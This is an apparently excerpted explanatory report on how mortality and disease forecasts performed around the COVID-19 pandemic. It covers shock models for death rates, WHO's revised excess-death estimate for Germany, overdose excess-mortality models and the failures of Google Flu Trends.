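Extreme-value methods use a separate distribution for rare, large increases. In the version that Schnürch and colleagues tested in 2023, changes in k below a threshold follow a normal distribution, and changes above it follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which gives large values a much higher probability. They chose a threshold between the 85th and 95th percentiles of past changes. They recommend this method wherever extreme events matter, such as in calculating an insurer's reserves, and advise against deleting 2020 in those cases. But the forecasts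 start from the unadjusted 2020 value, so the method improves the range of outcomes more than the central forecast.

### A jump that fades

Liu and Zhou (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Pandemic*, developed a model in which the effect of a shock fades at a different speed for each cause of death. They fitted it to death rates of US men from 1968 to 2023, divided into 13 age groups and six groups of causes. In the first year of a shock, each age group and cause has its own jump in the logarithm of the death rate. In the τth year after that, the model multiplies the jump by

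π(τ) = γ β^α τ^(α−1) e^(−βτ)

The three parameters set the size of the later effect (γ), when it peaks (α) and how fast it disappears (β). Each cause has its own set. The published sizes for two of the groups, as a share of the 2020 jump, are as follows.

| Cause of death | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other causes, including COVID-19 | 100% | 132% | 65% | 17% | 3% |
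| External causes, such as accidents | 100% | 110% | 98% | 73% | 50% |

The pandemic's effect on deaths in the COVID-19 group was nearly over by 2023, while its effect on deaths from external causes was fading slowly. A forecaster who assumed the effect faded at the same rate for all causes would have missed this difference, particularly at younger ages, where accidents and overdoses account for a large share of deaths.

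The close match with 2021–2023 is weak evidence for the shape of the curve. Each cause has three parameters that control how the jump fades and only three years of data after it, so the curve could match almost any pattern. The 2024 figures were the first real test of the curve's shape.

Liu and Zhou made two forecasts for 2024, both starting from the observed 2023 rates. One kept the remaining pandemic effect unchanged, and the other let it continue to fade. The table gives the errors for the 78 combinations of age and cause, weighted in three ways. The RMSE is for log death rates, so 0.05 is an error of roughly 5%.

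| Weighting | RMSE, no further fading | RMSE, fading | Mean percentage error, no further fading | Mean percentage error, fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0914 | 0.0898 | 6.95% | 6.65% |
| By population | 0.0908 | 0.0825 | 6.83% | 6.06% |
| By number of deaths | 0.0604 | 0.0476 | 4.22% | 3.53% |

Letting the pandemic effect fade reduced the RMSE by 21% when the researchers weighted errors by deaths, but by only 2% when they weighted all rates equally. The comparison forecast was also easy to beat because it assumed that the pandemic effect would stop shrinking in 2024, although US life expectancy had already risen in both 2022 and 2023. A plain Lee–Carter model or the persistence forecast would have been a harder test, but the researchers compare against neither.

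The same model's 90% prediction interval for men's remaining life expectancy at age 35 in 2024 was 42.86 to 43.67 years. The actual figure was 43.58, near the top of the range. The lower limit drops sharply in 2026 because the model includes a chance of about 1.9% a year of a new shock, so by the third year more than 5% of the simulated futures contain one. That probability is very uncertain because it is based on a single event in 56 years.

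### Four scenarios scored on 2022 and 2023

Nalmpatian, Heumann and Pilz (2024), in *Forecasting Mortality Trends*, compared assumptions about the years after 2021 in Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. They used a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth surface to death rates by age and year instead of a fixed formula, and tested four scenarios against the death rates of 2022 and 2023:

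- COVID-19 has no further effect, so the model uses data only to 2019.
- The full effect of 2020–2021 continues.
- The effect shrinks exponentially.
- The old trend resumes, with an adjustment for the people who died early.

No scenario was best everywhere. Among 80-year-olds, death rates in the Netherlands followed the forecast with the full pandemic effect, while those in Italy and the United States were closer to the forecast with a fading effect. Finnish rates were higher than forecast. For older men in general, both of these forecasts were more accurate than the other two. For younger age groups in Italy and the Netherlands, the forecast that ignored the pandemic was the most accurate.

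Nalmpatian and colleagues conclude that a fading effect was the most consistent assumption, especially for middle-aged and elderly people. This assumption lies between no effect and a full one, so it was unlikely to be far wrong over two years. The test also doesn't show how fast the effect fades, because the researchers set that rate in advance.

Complete death rates by single year of age were not yet available, so the researchers estimated the rates for the test data from weekly deaths in broad age bands, using the age pattern of 2015–2019. If the pandemic changed that pattern within a band, some of the measured error comes from this estimation.

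### Tests on calmer decades

Much of the evidence that mortality forecasts work comes from rolling-origin tests on years without a major shock. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a working paper from the US Social Security Administration, tested two methods on 16 industrialised countries. The training cut-off started at 1979 and moved forward one year at a time. For the United States, whose data ended in 2002, this produced 23 forecasts one year ahead, 22 forecasts two years ahead, and so on, down to one forecast 23 years ahead.

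The two methods were a version of Lee–Carter and a set of equations, one for each age group, that forecast each year's improvement from the previous year's. Their central forecasts were similar. Both typically overestimated death rates, particularly at 65 and over, and so underestimated life expectancy. ONS's average projection made the same error over a similar period, but the error changed direction after 2010, which a test on the 1980s and 1990s could not have shown.

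*A Practitioner-Oriented Evaluation of Mortality Forecasting Methods* (Grossman and Wilson, 2025) tested nine models and three averages of models on Australian data, forecasting 30 years ahead from 1950, 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990. Every model could use data back to 1921. An age-period-cohort model, the type that ONS now uses, performed best overall, followed by a simple method that extends the trend at each age.

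They did not include a persistence forecast, but their published life expectancies are enough to calculate one. The table shows the error, in years, of forecasts of men's life expectancy ten years ahead.

| Forecast made in | Actual change over ten years | Persistence | Trend at each age | Lee–Carter | Age-period-cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | −0.52 | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.59 | 2.93 |
| 1970 | +3.66 | 3.66 | 2.42 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
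| 1980 | +2.89 | 2.89 | 1.84 | 2.66 | 0.55 |
| 1990 | +2.97 | 2.97 | 1.15 | 2.16 | 0.44 |

Australian men's life expectancy fell slightly in the 1960s, and the age-period-cohort model had the largest error of all nine models for that decade. From 1970 onwards, the same model was much more accurate than persistence, which assumes no change. Which model did best therefore depended on whether life expectancy kept rising, and no model could have predicted that in 1960.

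The results also depend on the software and the starting year. The researchers ran Lee–Carter in two popular software packages. Over 30 years, its average error in men's death rates was 0.078 in one and 0.049 in the other, compared with 0.019 for the age-period-cohort model. The starting year mattered even more. In the second package, Lee–Carter's error 30 years ahead was 0.216 for the forecast made in 1950 and 0.020 for the one made in 1990. The age-period-cohort model's error for the 1990 forecast was 0.019, so a single holdout starting that year would have made the two models look about equally accurate for men.

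Averaging several models protects against choosing a bad one. The mean of five models had an average error of 0.027 for men, worse than the best model but much better than Lee–Carter in either package. Forecasters can also weight each model based on how well it predicted later years not used for fitting, a method called leave-future-out validation. Weights chosen this way in years without a pandemic favor models that follow the trend, so they are a poor guide to which model will handle a pandemic best.

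### Machine learning against simple models

Nalmpatian and colleagues also tested a machine-learning method. They fitted a Lee–Carter model to each country and sex, then trained gradient boosting, the tree-based technique behind XGBoost, to correct the model's errors using age, year, year of birth, sex and country. Decision trees cannot continue a trend beyond their training years, so they extended the corrected death rates with a random walk with drift, as in an ordinary Lee–Carter forecast.

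The models were fitted to data up to 2010 and tested on 2011–2019. The table shows the RMSE in deaths per 1,000 people, averaged over men and women.

| Country | Lee–Carter | Age-period-cohort | Lee–Carter with gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2.50 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Germany | 5.00 | 4.55 | 4.20 |
| Italy | 4.35 | 2.30 | 3.50 |
| Netherlands | 3.25 | 2.90 | 2.55 |
| United States | 3.85 | 1.90 | 2.25 |
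| Average | 3.79 | 2.91 | 3.05 |

Boosting improved on plain Lee–Carter for nine of the ten combinations of country and sex. It was more accurate than the age-period-cohort model for five combinations, less accurate for four and tied for one, and its average error was slightly higher than that model's. It matched the training years much better than either simple model, so part of what it learned did not carry over to later years. It also took about 13 times as long to fit as Lee–Carter.

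The researchers' preferred method, the generalised additive model, had lower errors than all three, but they fitted it to data up to 2015 and tested it only on 2016–2019. Its forecasts reached at most four years ahead, while the others reached nine. Because errors usually grow the further ahead a model forecasts, its advantage may come entirely from its shorter forecasts.

Other comparisons have favoured machine learning. Grossman and Wilson describe work by Li (2022) in which a neural network that combined several models gave the best forecasts for older American men. Combining models may be a more promising use of machine learning than correcting a single one, since the network can draw on methods that make different errors. But it would still have to learn from past years how to combine them.

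### Whether the intervals contained 2020

A central forecast made in 2019 could not have included the pandemic, but a good interval should have allowed for one. In the earlier example, where ordinary yearly changes have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for k in 2020 runs from about −33.0 to −29.1. The actual value of −26 is five standard deviations above the forecast. Under a normal distribution, a value that far above the forecast would occur about once in four million years, but the 1918 influenza pandemic had happened only a century earlier.

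In a 2023 paper, Schnürch and colleagues tested forecast intervals on real data by fitting several models to 1981–2010 and forecasting 2011–2020. The models' central forecasts were about equally accurate, and all were least accurate in 2020. In every year, every model's 95% intervals contained well under 95% of the death rates. Coverage was particularly low in 2020 for the random walk and the version that gives the worst year its own term. The extreme-value and regime-switching models had better coverage further ahead, partly because some of the regime-switching model's intervals were very wide.

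This was a lenient test for 2020 because the uncertainty in a random walk grows with the square root of the number of years ahead. An interval for 2020 is about three times as wide when the forecast starts in 2010 as when it starts in 2019. In the example, the wider interval would reach 6.2 above the forecast and contain a shock of 5.0. Even so, the models' intervals missed too many of the 2020 death rates.

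A model fitted to data that include wars and pandemics can also seem to overstate uncertainty when it is tested on calm years. In the 16-country test, the 90% intervals for life expectancy contained the actual figure more than 90% of the time, so the working paper describes them as too wide. For countries with long records, the researcher deliberately kept the world wars and the 1918 pandemic in the fitting data. Intervals that allowed for such events were bound to look too wide between 1980 and 2004, when nothing comparable happened. Even in those years, however, Lee–Carter's intervals for death rates at the oldest ages were much too narrow.

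The length of the fitting period involves a similar trade-off. Schnürch and colleagues compared fitting all parts of their shock models to the full historical record with fitting the ordinary trend to 1981–2010 only. The shorter period gave clearly smaller errors from 2011 to 2019, but not in 2020. The long records had made the models too pessimistic, which brought their forecasts closer to actual mortality in a pandemic year. Choosing the model with the smallest error in 2020 would therefore have favored one that was too pessimistic for ordinary years.

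The researchers estimated the size and frequency of shocks from all available years, which go back to 1900 for some countries, and the ordinary trend from the most recent 30. Recent data alone would not have revealed the risk of shocks before the pandemic. When the researchers tested whether the yearly changes in k followed a normal distribution, data up to 2019 gave no significant evidence against it in any of 27 populations, after correction for multiple testing. With 2020 included, the test rejected the normal distribution in 12 of them.

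## Expected deaths for 2020 and 2021

Most mortality forecasts made in 2019 were too low for the next two years, and researchers turned the size of that error into a measure of the pandemic. Excess deaths are the number of people who died minus the number that a model, fitted to earlier years, expected:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Counts of COVID-19 deaths depend on how many people a country tests and how its doctors fill in death certificates, whereas excess deaths are calculated from counts of all deaths. Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full, minus deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as flu deaths avoided through lockdowns. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, compared with the 5.42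 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported to WHO.

The expected deaths are an extrapolation that nobody can check, because nobody will ever observe how many people would have died in 2020 without the pandemic. An old forecast of UK life expectancy in 2024, by contrast, can now be compared with the actual figure. Small errors in the expected deaths also matter, because excess deaths are the difference between two large numbers. If 1.06 million people die and a model expects 1.00 million, the estimated excess is 60,000. If the model should have expected 1.02 million, the true excess is 40,000, so an error of about 2% in the expected deaths has inflated the excess by half.

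### The WHO estimate for Germany

In May 2022 WHO estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* (Ferenci, 2023) reports an estimate of 85,123 from the World Mortality Dataset, an international collection of death counts. Germany registers deaths reliably, so the estimates differed because they used different numbers of expected deaths.

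Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe how WHO's team calculated it. For 100 countries with monthly death counts, they fitted a model, usually to 2015–2019:

ln(expected deaths) = trend over the years + seasonal pattern over the months

The trend was a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces that can bend to follow the data. The team used the software's default settings to control how much the curve bent, then extended it to 2020 and 2021.

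The German estimate was wrong partly because of a correction to the data. WHO scales up a country's death counts when it judges that the official registers miss some deaths. It scaled up the German counts for 2016 to 2018, although they needed no correction, and this introduced a measurement shift that made 2019 look low by comparison. Science Media Center's *Global excess mortality due to COVID-19* (2022) explains that deaths really had been low in 2019, after a severe flu season in 2018. The spline bent downwards to follow the 2019 figure and kept falling, so the expected deaths were too low and the excess was too high.

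A small example shows how much one low year can matter. Suppose a country has 100, 102, 104 and 106 thousand deaths in 2015 to 2018, 103 thousand in 2019, and 112 thousand in each of 2020 and 2021.

| Method | Expected in 2020 | Expected in 2021 | Excess over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2015–2019 | 103 | 103 | 18 |
| Straight line | 106 | 107 | 11 |
| Very flexible curve | 100 | 97 | 27 |

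The flexible curve passes through every point and then continues in the direction of its last step, which exaggerates the behavior of WHO's spline. If deaths had stayed on trend in 2019, at 108 thousand, both the line and the curve would have predicted 110 thousand for 2020 and 112 thousand for 2021. The low 2019 count reduces the line's two-year total by 9 thousand and the curve's by 25 thousand.

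University of Washington Biostatistics quotes Jon Wakefield, who led the modelling, as saying that "almost straight away, we realized there was a problem." His team went back to the uncorrected German counts and replaced the spline with a straight line, which gave 122,000 excess deaths. The change raised expected deaths by about 4%, which was enough to cut the excess by 37% because roughly two million people died in Germany over the two years.

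Sweden's estimate rose instead, from 11,300 to 13,400, when WHO switched to uncorrected counts and a straight line. WHO had previously scaled up the Swedish count for 2019 and applied the same factor to 2020 and 2021. Msemburi and colleagues report that the two revisions did not substantially change the global total.

The original 95% interval for Germany, 161,000 to 229,000, did not contain the team's revised figure. It accounted for uncertainty in fitting the chosen curve to the chosen counts, but not for the possibility that either choice was wrong. The revised interval, 101,000 to 143,000, has the same limitation.

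It is unclear how much of the German error came from the spline alone. Msemburi and colleagues found that a spline and a straight line gave similar results on the uncorrected counts. Ferenci also fitted a spline to uncorrected German data for 2015–2019, and it still turned downwards, but this reconstruction was probably more flexible than WHO's original. WHO's trend depended on the calendar year, so with five years of data it could have at most five adjustable coefficients. Ferenci's trend depended on the day, which allowed more, and Ferenci assumed that WHO had used the software's usual limit of ten.

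Both agree that a spline can be too sensitive to the last year before the pandemic. Yet WHO's team switched to a straight line only for Germany and Sweden. The statistician Christoph Rothe described this step to the Science Media Center as an ad hoc calculation. Estimates for other countries with an unusual 2019 may have similar errors that attracted less attention.

### Other estimates for Germany

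The German figure changed repeatedly. *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration*, a 2023 study of German mortality, notes that WHO's downloadable dataset later gave 101,505, which appeared in none of the publications explaining the revisions. Rothe regards two lower German estimates as more reliable.

| Estimate | Excess deaths in Germany, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|
| WHO, May 2022 | 195,000 |
| WHO's team, revised | 122,000 |
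| WHO, later dataset | 101,505 |
| World Mortality Dataset | 85,123 |
| Federal Statistical Office | about 70,000 |
| De Nicola, Kauermann and Höhle | about 35,000 |

German authorities counted 115,537 COVID-19 deaths over the same period. Excess deaths can be lower than that number if some of those people would have died in that period anyway, or if deaths from other causes, such as flu, fell.

The estimates probably differ partly because the methods handle ageing differently. As a population ages, the number of deaths can rise even while the death rate at every age falls. A method based on death counts has to capture ageing through the trend in those counts, which is hard to estimate from five years that include one bad flu season. The lowest estimate comes from a method that adjusts for age structure directly. *An update on excess mortality in the second year* (De Nicola and Kauermann,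 2022) uses the same method and puts German deaths in 2021 only about 2.3% above the expected number.

### Simulated deaths with a known truth

Nobody can observe the true expected deaths, so Ferenci tested the methods on simulated data. The simulation generated weekly deaths for 2000–2023 by combining a smooth long-term trend, a seasonal cycle, random winter peaks for flu and random summer peaks for heat waves, with values set to resemble German deaths. Ferenci fitted each method to the data up to 2019, compared its predicted yearly totals for 2020–2023 with the simulated totals, and averaged the errors over 1,000 repetitions.

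Ferenci compared four methods: an average of past years, a straight line, a spline like WHO's, and Acosta and Irizarry's spline, which lets the trend bend only once every several years. Ferenci also changed the long-term trend to see whether the ranking of the methods held. The table gives the mean squared error of each method with its best settings.

| Method | German-like trend | Steady fall | No trend | Rise, then fall |
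|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 930 | 961 | 969 | 8,014 |
| Straight line | 366 | 70 | 1,150 | 10,703 |
| WHO-type spline | 553 | 89 | 1,418 | 8,067 |
| Acosta–Irizarry spline | 388 | 73 | 1,182 | 8,380 |

The errors can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the four simulated countries have very different numbers of deaths. On the German-like trend, the straight line and the Acosta–Irizarry method did almost equally well, the WHO-type spline did worse, and the average did worst by far. The average had the smallest error when deaths had no trend, which is rare in practice. It was also narrowly the best when deaths rose until about 2013 and then fell, and the straight line was the worst in that case.

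These figures overstate every method's accuracy, because Ferenci could choose the best settings after seeing the simulated outcome. A forecaster in 2019 had to choose them in advance, and some methods were much more sensitive to that choice than others. The straight line's accuracy depended heavily on its starting year, because of the same trade-off between long and short fitting periods as in the UK projections. The Acosta–Irizarry method was much less sensitive to the starting year, and with seven or fewer years of data it fits a straight line.

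The WHO-type spline did best when Ferenci restricted it to three coefficients. It was acceptable with up to five, but only with a fitting period longer than 2015–2019. Ferenci concludes that stiff splines are usable, and recommends plotting the data and the prediction before trusting the results. A plot of the German prediction would probably have revealed the error before publication.

Unlike real data, the simulation has a long-term trend that continues smoothly past 2019, with no change like the UK slowdown after 2010. A method that follows the trend well before 2019 therefore tends to do well afterwards.

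### Sixty-six reference windows

Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, calculated excess deaths for 33 high-income countries using all 66 possible reference windows of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019, from a single year to all eleven. For each window, they averaged the death rates in each of five age bands, multiplied the averages by each band's population in 2020 and 2021, and added up the results to get the expected deaths.

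| Country | Lowest excess | Highest excess | Change in mortality, 2009–10 to 2018–19 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4% | 18.7% | −2.6 |
| Germany | −4.3% | 4.6% | −6.7 |
| United Kingdom | −1.2% | 10.1% | −8.5 |
| Denmark | −18.6% | −0.2% | −17.1 |
| South Korea | −24.7% | −1.2% | −23.3 |

The table shows that the choice of window matters more in countries where death rates were changing. Age-adjusted death rates in the United States barely changed in the decade before the pandemic, so every window gives a similar number of expected deaths. South Korea's rates fell by nearly a quarter, so a window starting in 2009 gives far more expected deaths than one starting in 2019.

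For Germany, estimates range from about 90,000 fewer deaths than expected to about 90,000 more, depending on the window of past data used. All are below WHO's revised estimate of 122,000 more.

The ranking of countries varied much less across analyses than the estimates did. The United States had the highest excess in 50 of the 66 analyses and the second highest in 15, while South Korea had the lowest in 59. Six countries in the middle, including Austria and Germany, were too close to rank clearly. Levitt and colleagues conclude that comparisons between countries are more reliable than any single country's total, and advise against overinterpreting small differences.

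Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, compared 16 ways of estimating excess mortality for 2020 in 26 countries and found that rankings did change. The largest differences came from the choice between crude and age-adjusted death rates, and from the method of calculating the baseline, such as an average or a trend. Levitt and colleagues varied neither, since all 66 of their analyses average age-adjusted rates. Their results therefore show that rankings are stable when the window changes, but not that they are stable under any reasonable method.

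Whether a longer window is safer can depend on how unusual the recent years were. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) used 2010–2019 because Denmark had a severe flu season in 2017/18, and both Denmark and Sweden had very few deaths in 2019. Switching to 2015–2019 raised the expected deaths and lowered the excess in all four countries.

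### Averages and falling death rates

Levitt and colleagues estimate expected deaths from an average of past death rates, which doesn't account for the decline in those rates. Mortality fell between 2009 and 2019 in all 33 countries. The midpoint of 2015–2019 is three and a half years before the midpoint of 2020–2021. If death rates fall by 1.5% a year, the average is about 5% too high for 2020–2021, which is enough to hide a substantial excess.

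*Excess mortality due to Covid-19* (2021) shows the effect in real data by calculating expected deaths for 2020 in two ways from the same four years of data.

| Country | Deaths in 2020 relative to the average rates of 2016–2019 | Relative to the extrapolated trend |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.4% below | 0.9% above |
| Sweden | 3.0% above | 8.3% above |
| Spain | 14.8% above | almost unchanged |

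For Germany, the choice decides whether 2020 had any excess at all. Sweden's figure nearly triples.

Levitt and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees that mortality will keep falling. Wealthy countries have ageing populations, and those with very high life expectancy have less room to improve. If a model assumes a steep decline, a country can have a good year and still appear to have excess deaths because mortality did not fall as much as assumed. They also offer a compromise that gives older years less weight. When the weight halves with each year before 2019, the average German estimate rises from 1.1% to 3.1% and the Swedish one from −6.7% to −0.7%.

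The UK's experience after 2010 supports the warning about trends, but it does not justify the plain average. In South Korea, using the 2009–2019 average assumes that death rates would have risen back to their level of several years earlier, not just that they would have stopped falling. The persistence forecast, which repeats the 2019 rates, is a better choice for someone who doubts that mortality will keep falling. It is one of the 66 windows, but it relies entirely on 2019 having been a normal year, which was not the case in Sweden.

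### Overdose deaths in the United States

Forecasters can also choose between methods by comparing their accuracy on past data. Krishna, Charpignon and Majumder (2025), in *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality*, did this for monthly US deaths from drug and alcohol overdoses. They trained models on 2015–2018, compared them on 2019, refitted them to 2015–2019 and projected deaths for 2020–2023. They estimated the pandemic's toll as the difference between actual and projected deaths.

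One of the five models was SARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts each month from earlier months and the same season in previous years. The other four were neural networks. One was an LSTM, which processes a series one month at a time and keeps a running memory. Two were Seq2Seq models, which compress recent months into a summary and generate the following months from it. One of these also used attention, which lets a network weight some past months more than others. The last was a Transformer, which relies mainly on attention.

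| Model | Average error in 2019 | 2019 months inside the 95% interval | Excess deaths, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 4.84% | 54% | about 103,000 |
| LSTM | 4.04% | 97% | about 74,000 |
| Seq2Seq | 3.04% | 77% | about 120,000 |
| Seq2Seq with attention | 3.26% | 89% | about 116,000 |
| Transformer | 4.63% | 90% | about 137,000 |

The last column is each model's average monthly gap multiplied by 48 months. Krishna and colleagues give a total of 143,000 for the Transformer, which matches its root mean squared error multiplied by 48, but their LSTM and SARIMA totals use the average gap.

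The researchers prefer the LSTM and describe it as the most accurate model on 2019, but their own results show smaller errors for both Seq2Seq models. The LSTM's advantage was its intervals, but the evidence for this is also weak, because the researchers set the width of the networks' intervals from the errors on 2019 and then counted how many months of 2019 fell inside. Intervals set this way should cover about 95% of those months automatically, and the paper does not explain why the other networks' intervals covered fewer.

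Krishna and colleagues also cite the LSTM's smaller error in 2020–2023, 17% against 24% for SARIMA, as evidence for the LSTM, although they acknowledge that accuracy has no ordinary meaning for these years. The error in this period is the estimated excess, so ranking models by it favours whichever finds the smallest excess. A model that predicted overdose deaths in these years perfectly would have an error of zero and would estimate that the pandemic caused no extra overdose deaths.

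### What one calm year can establish

The 2019 test can reveal a bad model. SARIMA's 95% intervals contained only about half of the months in that ordinary year, so they were clearly too narrow to rely on for 2023.

This single test year gives little basis for ranking the other models. Their errors differ by less than two percentage points over the 12 months, and neighbouring months are too similar to count as independent tests. The researchers trained each network at least 30 times, but they tested every run on the same year, so the repeats only measure the effect of random starting values.

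The test also covered only one year, while the projection covered four. Suppose one model expects 6,000 deaths in every month and another expects the number to rise by 25 each month. In the first year they differ by 1,950 deaths, an average of 2.7%, which is less than the typical 2019 error of any of the five models. Over four years they differ by 29,400 deaths, 15 times as many. A one-year test could easily miss a difference that largely determines the final estimate. The networks' intervals have the same problem, because their width is based on one-year errors and is the same for December 2023 as for January 2020.

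Krishna and colleagues call 2019 stable, but they also say that overdose deaths were accelerating late in the year, and they prefer the LSTM partly because it followed the rise. The expected deaths for 2020 and 2021 depend on whether that rise would have continued without the pandemic, which a test on 2019 cannot show. Krishna and colleagues accept that a new drug or a change in policy could have altered the trend anyway.

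An earlier study by Chandra and colleagues (2024) used SARIMA to estimate just over 25,000 excess overdose deaths between March 2020 and August 2021, with an interval from 2,800 to 48,500. Krishna and colleagues, who cite the study, consider that interval too wide to be practical, but it may accurately reflect how little can be predicted from the earlier years.

Forthun and colleagues had more data for the Nordic countries. They checked their models against 2007–2019 and set the width of their intervals from the errors they found. For Sweden in 2020 they estimated 75 excess deaths per 100,000 people, with an interval from 29 to 122, or about 60% either side. WHO's revised interval for Sweden, which covers two years, is only about 13% either side. The wider interval is more believable because it reflects the models' errors in years without a pandemic.

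## Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from a network of doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, and publishes each figure one to two weeks later. In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, a public website that used Google searches to estimate the same figure within about a day. Anyone could check each estimate once the CDC published its figure.

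### Forty-five searches out of 50 million

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explained the method. The team, from Google and CDC, counted the 50 million most common US searches for each week from 2003, and divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week. Their model has a single input:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q) + error

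P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches related to flu. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

To decide which searches counted as related to flu, a program tested each of the 50 million alone as Q in each of nine regions, fitting 450 million models. It ranked the searches by how closely the resulting estimates followed CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fit. The researchers then combined the top searches one at a time and got the best match with 45.

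All 45 searches in the model concerned flu, similar illnesses or their treatment, but 19 of the 55 ranked next had nothing to do with flu. "High school basketball" was in the top 100, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply after the 81st search, "oscar nominations", was added. Both events take place every winter, so searches for them rise and fall with flu.

Such matches are almost inevitable when there are far more candidate searches than observations. The team had 128 weeks of data for each region, from only four winters. Suppose that flu peaks in one of ten weeks each winter, and that 500,000 of the searches are for winter topics that each peak in one of those weeks at random. Each of these searches has a (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000, chance of peaking in the same week as flu in all four winters, so about 50 would do so by luck. Requiring a match in nine regions removes many coincidences,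 but it is less effective for topics that follow the same calendar nationwide.

Keeping only the top 45 search queries removed the obviously irrelevant ones, but not those that sound relevant and follow winter more closely than flu, such as searches for cold remedies. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector" in *The Parable of Google Flu*.

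Google Flu Trends passed a temporal holdout. On 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures, higher than the 0.90 in the fitting period. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were exactly twice the official figure every week would have a correlation of 1. *Social media*, a review of new tools for tracking outbreaks, incorrectly describes the 0.97 as 97% accuracy. The holdout covered only one full flu season, which was an ordinary one. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates.

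### The 2009 pandemic

The first large error was an underestimate. A new strain of H1N1 flu, known as swine flu, reached the US in April 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with official data and found that the system had missed the spring wave. Nationally, flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.5%. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, compared with an estimate of 1.4%, although Google's figure covered the whole state.

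In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues, also from Google and CDC, traced part of the error to the choice of searches. Searches about flu complications and their symptoms, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 48% of the model's search volume, but during the pandemic people made fewer of them than the level of illness would have predicted. The virus also arrived in spring, when people may describe their symptoms differently. The official figure may have shifted too, because people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks. Together these changes produced a concept shift, in which the same share of searches corresponded to more doctor visits.

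Google launched a new version on 24 September 2009, fitted to the original data plus the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 searches instead of about 40 and kept only 11 of the old ones. Searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the new version's search volume, up from 8% in the old one.

| Period | Correlation, original | Correlation, updated | RMSE, original (points) | RMSE, updated (points) |
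|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| First wave, March–August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.945 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, August–December 2009 | 0.916 | 0.985 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The RMSE is in percentage points of doctor visits. The original model had its largest errors in the second wave, when it seriously underestimated flu activity even though its correlation was above 0.9.

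Google fitted the updated model to data from the first wave and the first six weeks of the second, so its score for the first wave doesn't show how well it predicts new data. Cook and colleagues also left out two weeks around the start of May because of the intense media attention. Those weeks would have best shown how a rush of searches from healthy people affected each model's estimates.

### Too high in 100 of 108 weeks

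Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its models every year, but according to Lazer and colleagues, the 2009 US version ran with few changes until October 2013. Its estimates were more than 50% too high for the 2011–12 season, and too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that Google's figure was more than double CDC's.

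At the peak of the 2012–13 season, flu-like illness accounted for 6.1% of doctor visits, while Google's estimate reached 10.6%. Olson and colleagues found that the estimates also put the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. Official figures would have been falling by the time Google's estimates peaked, which may be why the estimate for a single week could be more than double the official figure.

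The same study separates the years Google used for fitting from the years of real use. R² here is the squared correlation between the estimates and the official figures, so it does not measure errors in the overall level of the estimates.

| Area | Original, fitting years | Original, later use | Updated, fitting years | Updated, later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
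| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Performance fell in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the updated model in New York, which had matched the city's data poorly during fitting. The national R² for 2012–13 alone was 0.90, even though the estimates were far too high.

### What changed the searches

Lazer and colleagues argue that Google's own changes to its search engine are the most likely cause of the system's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". A person who types "flu" and then clicks on a suggested search for flu treatments adds a flu search even though they are no sicker. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with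 the system's errors.

A small change in how people searched could have had a large effect on the estimates. For example, if β₁ is 1 and a 1% share of flu searches used to correspond to 2% of doctor visits, search suggestions that raised the share of flu searches by a third, to 1.33%, would raise the estimate to about 2.7% with no change in illness. This would be a measurement shift caused by Google, which also ran the model. Google changed its search engine often, and its search blog listed 86 changes for June and July 2012 alone.

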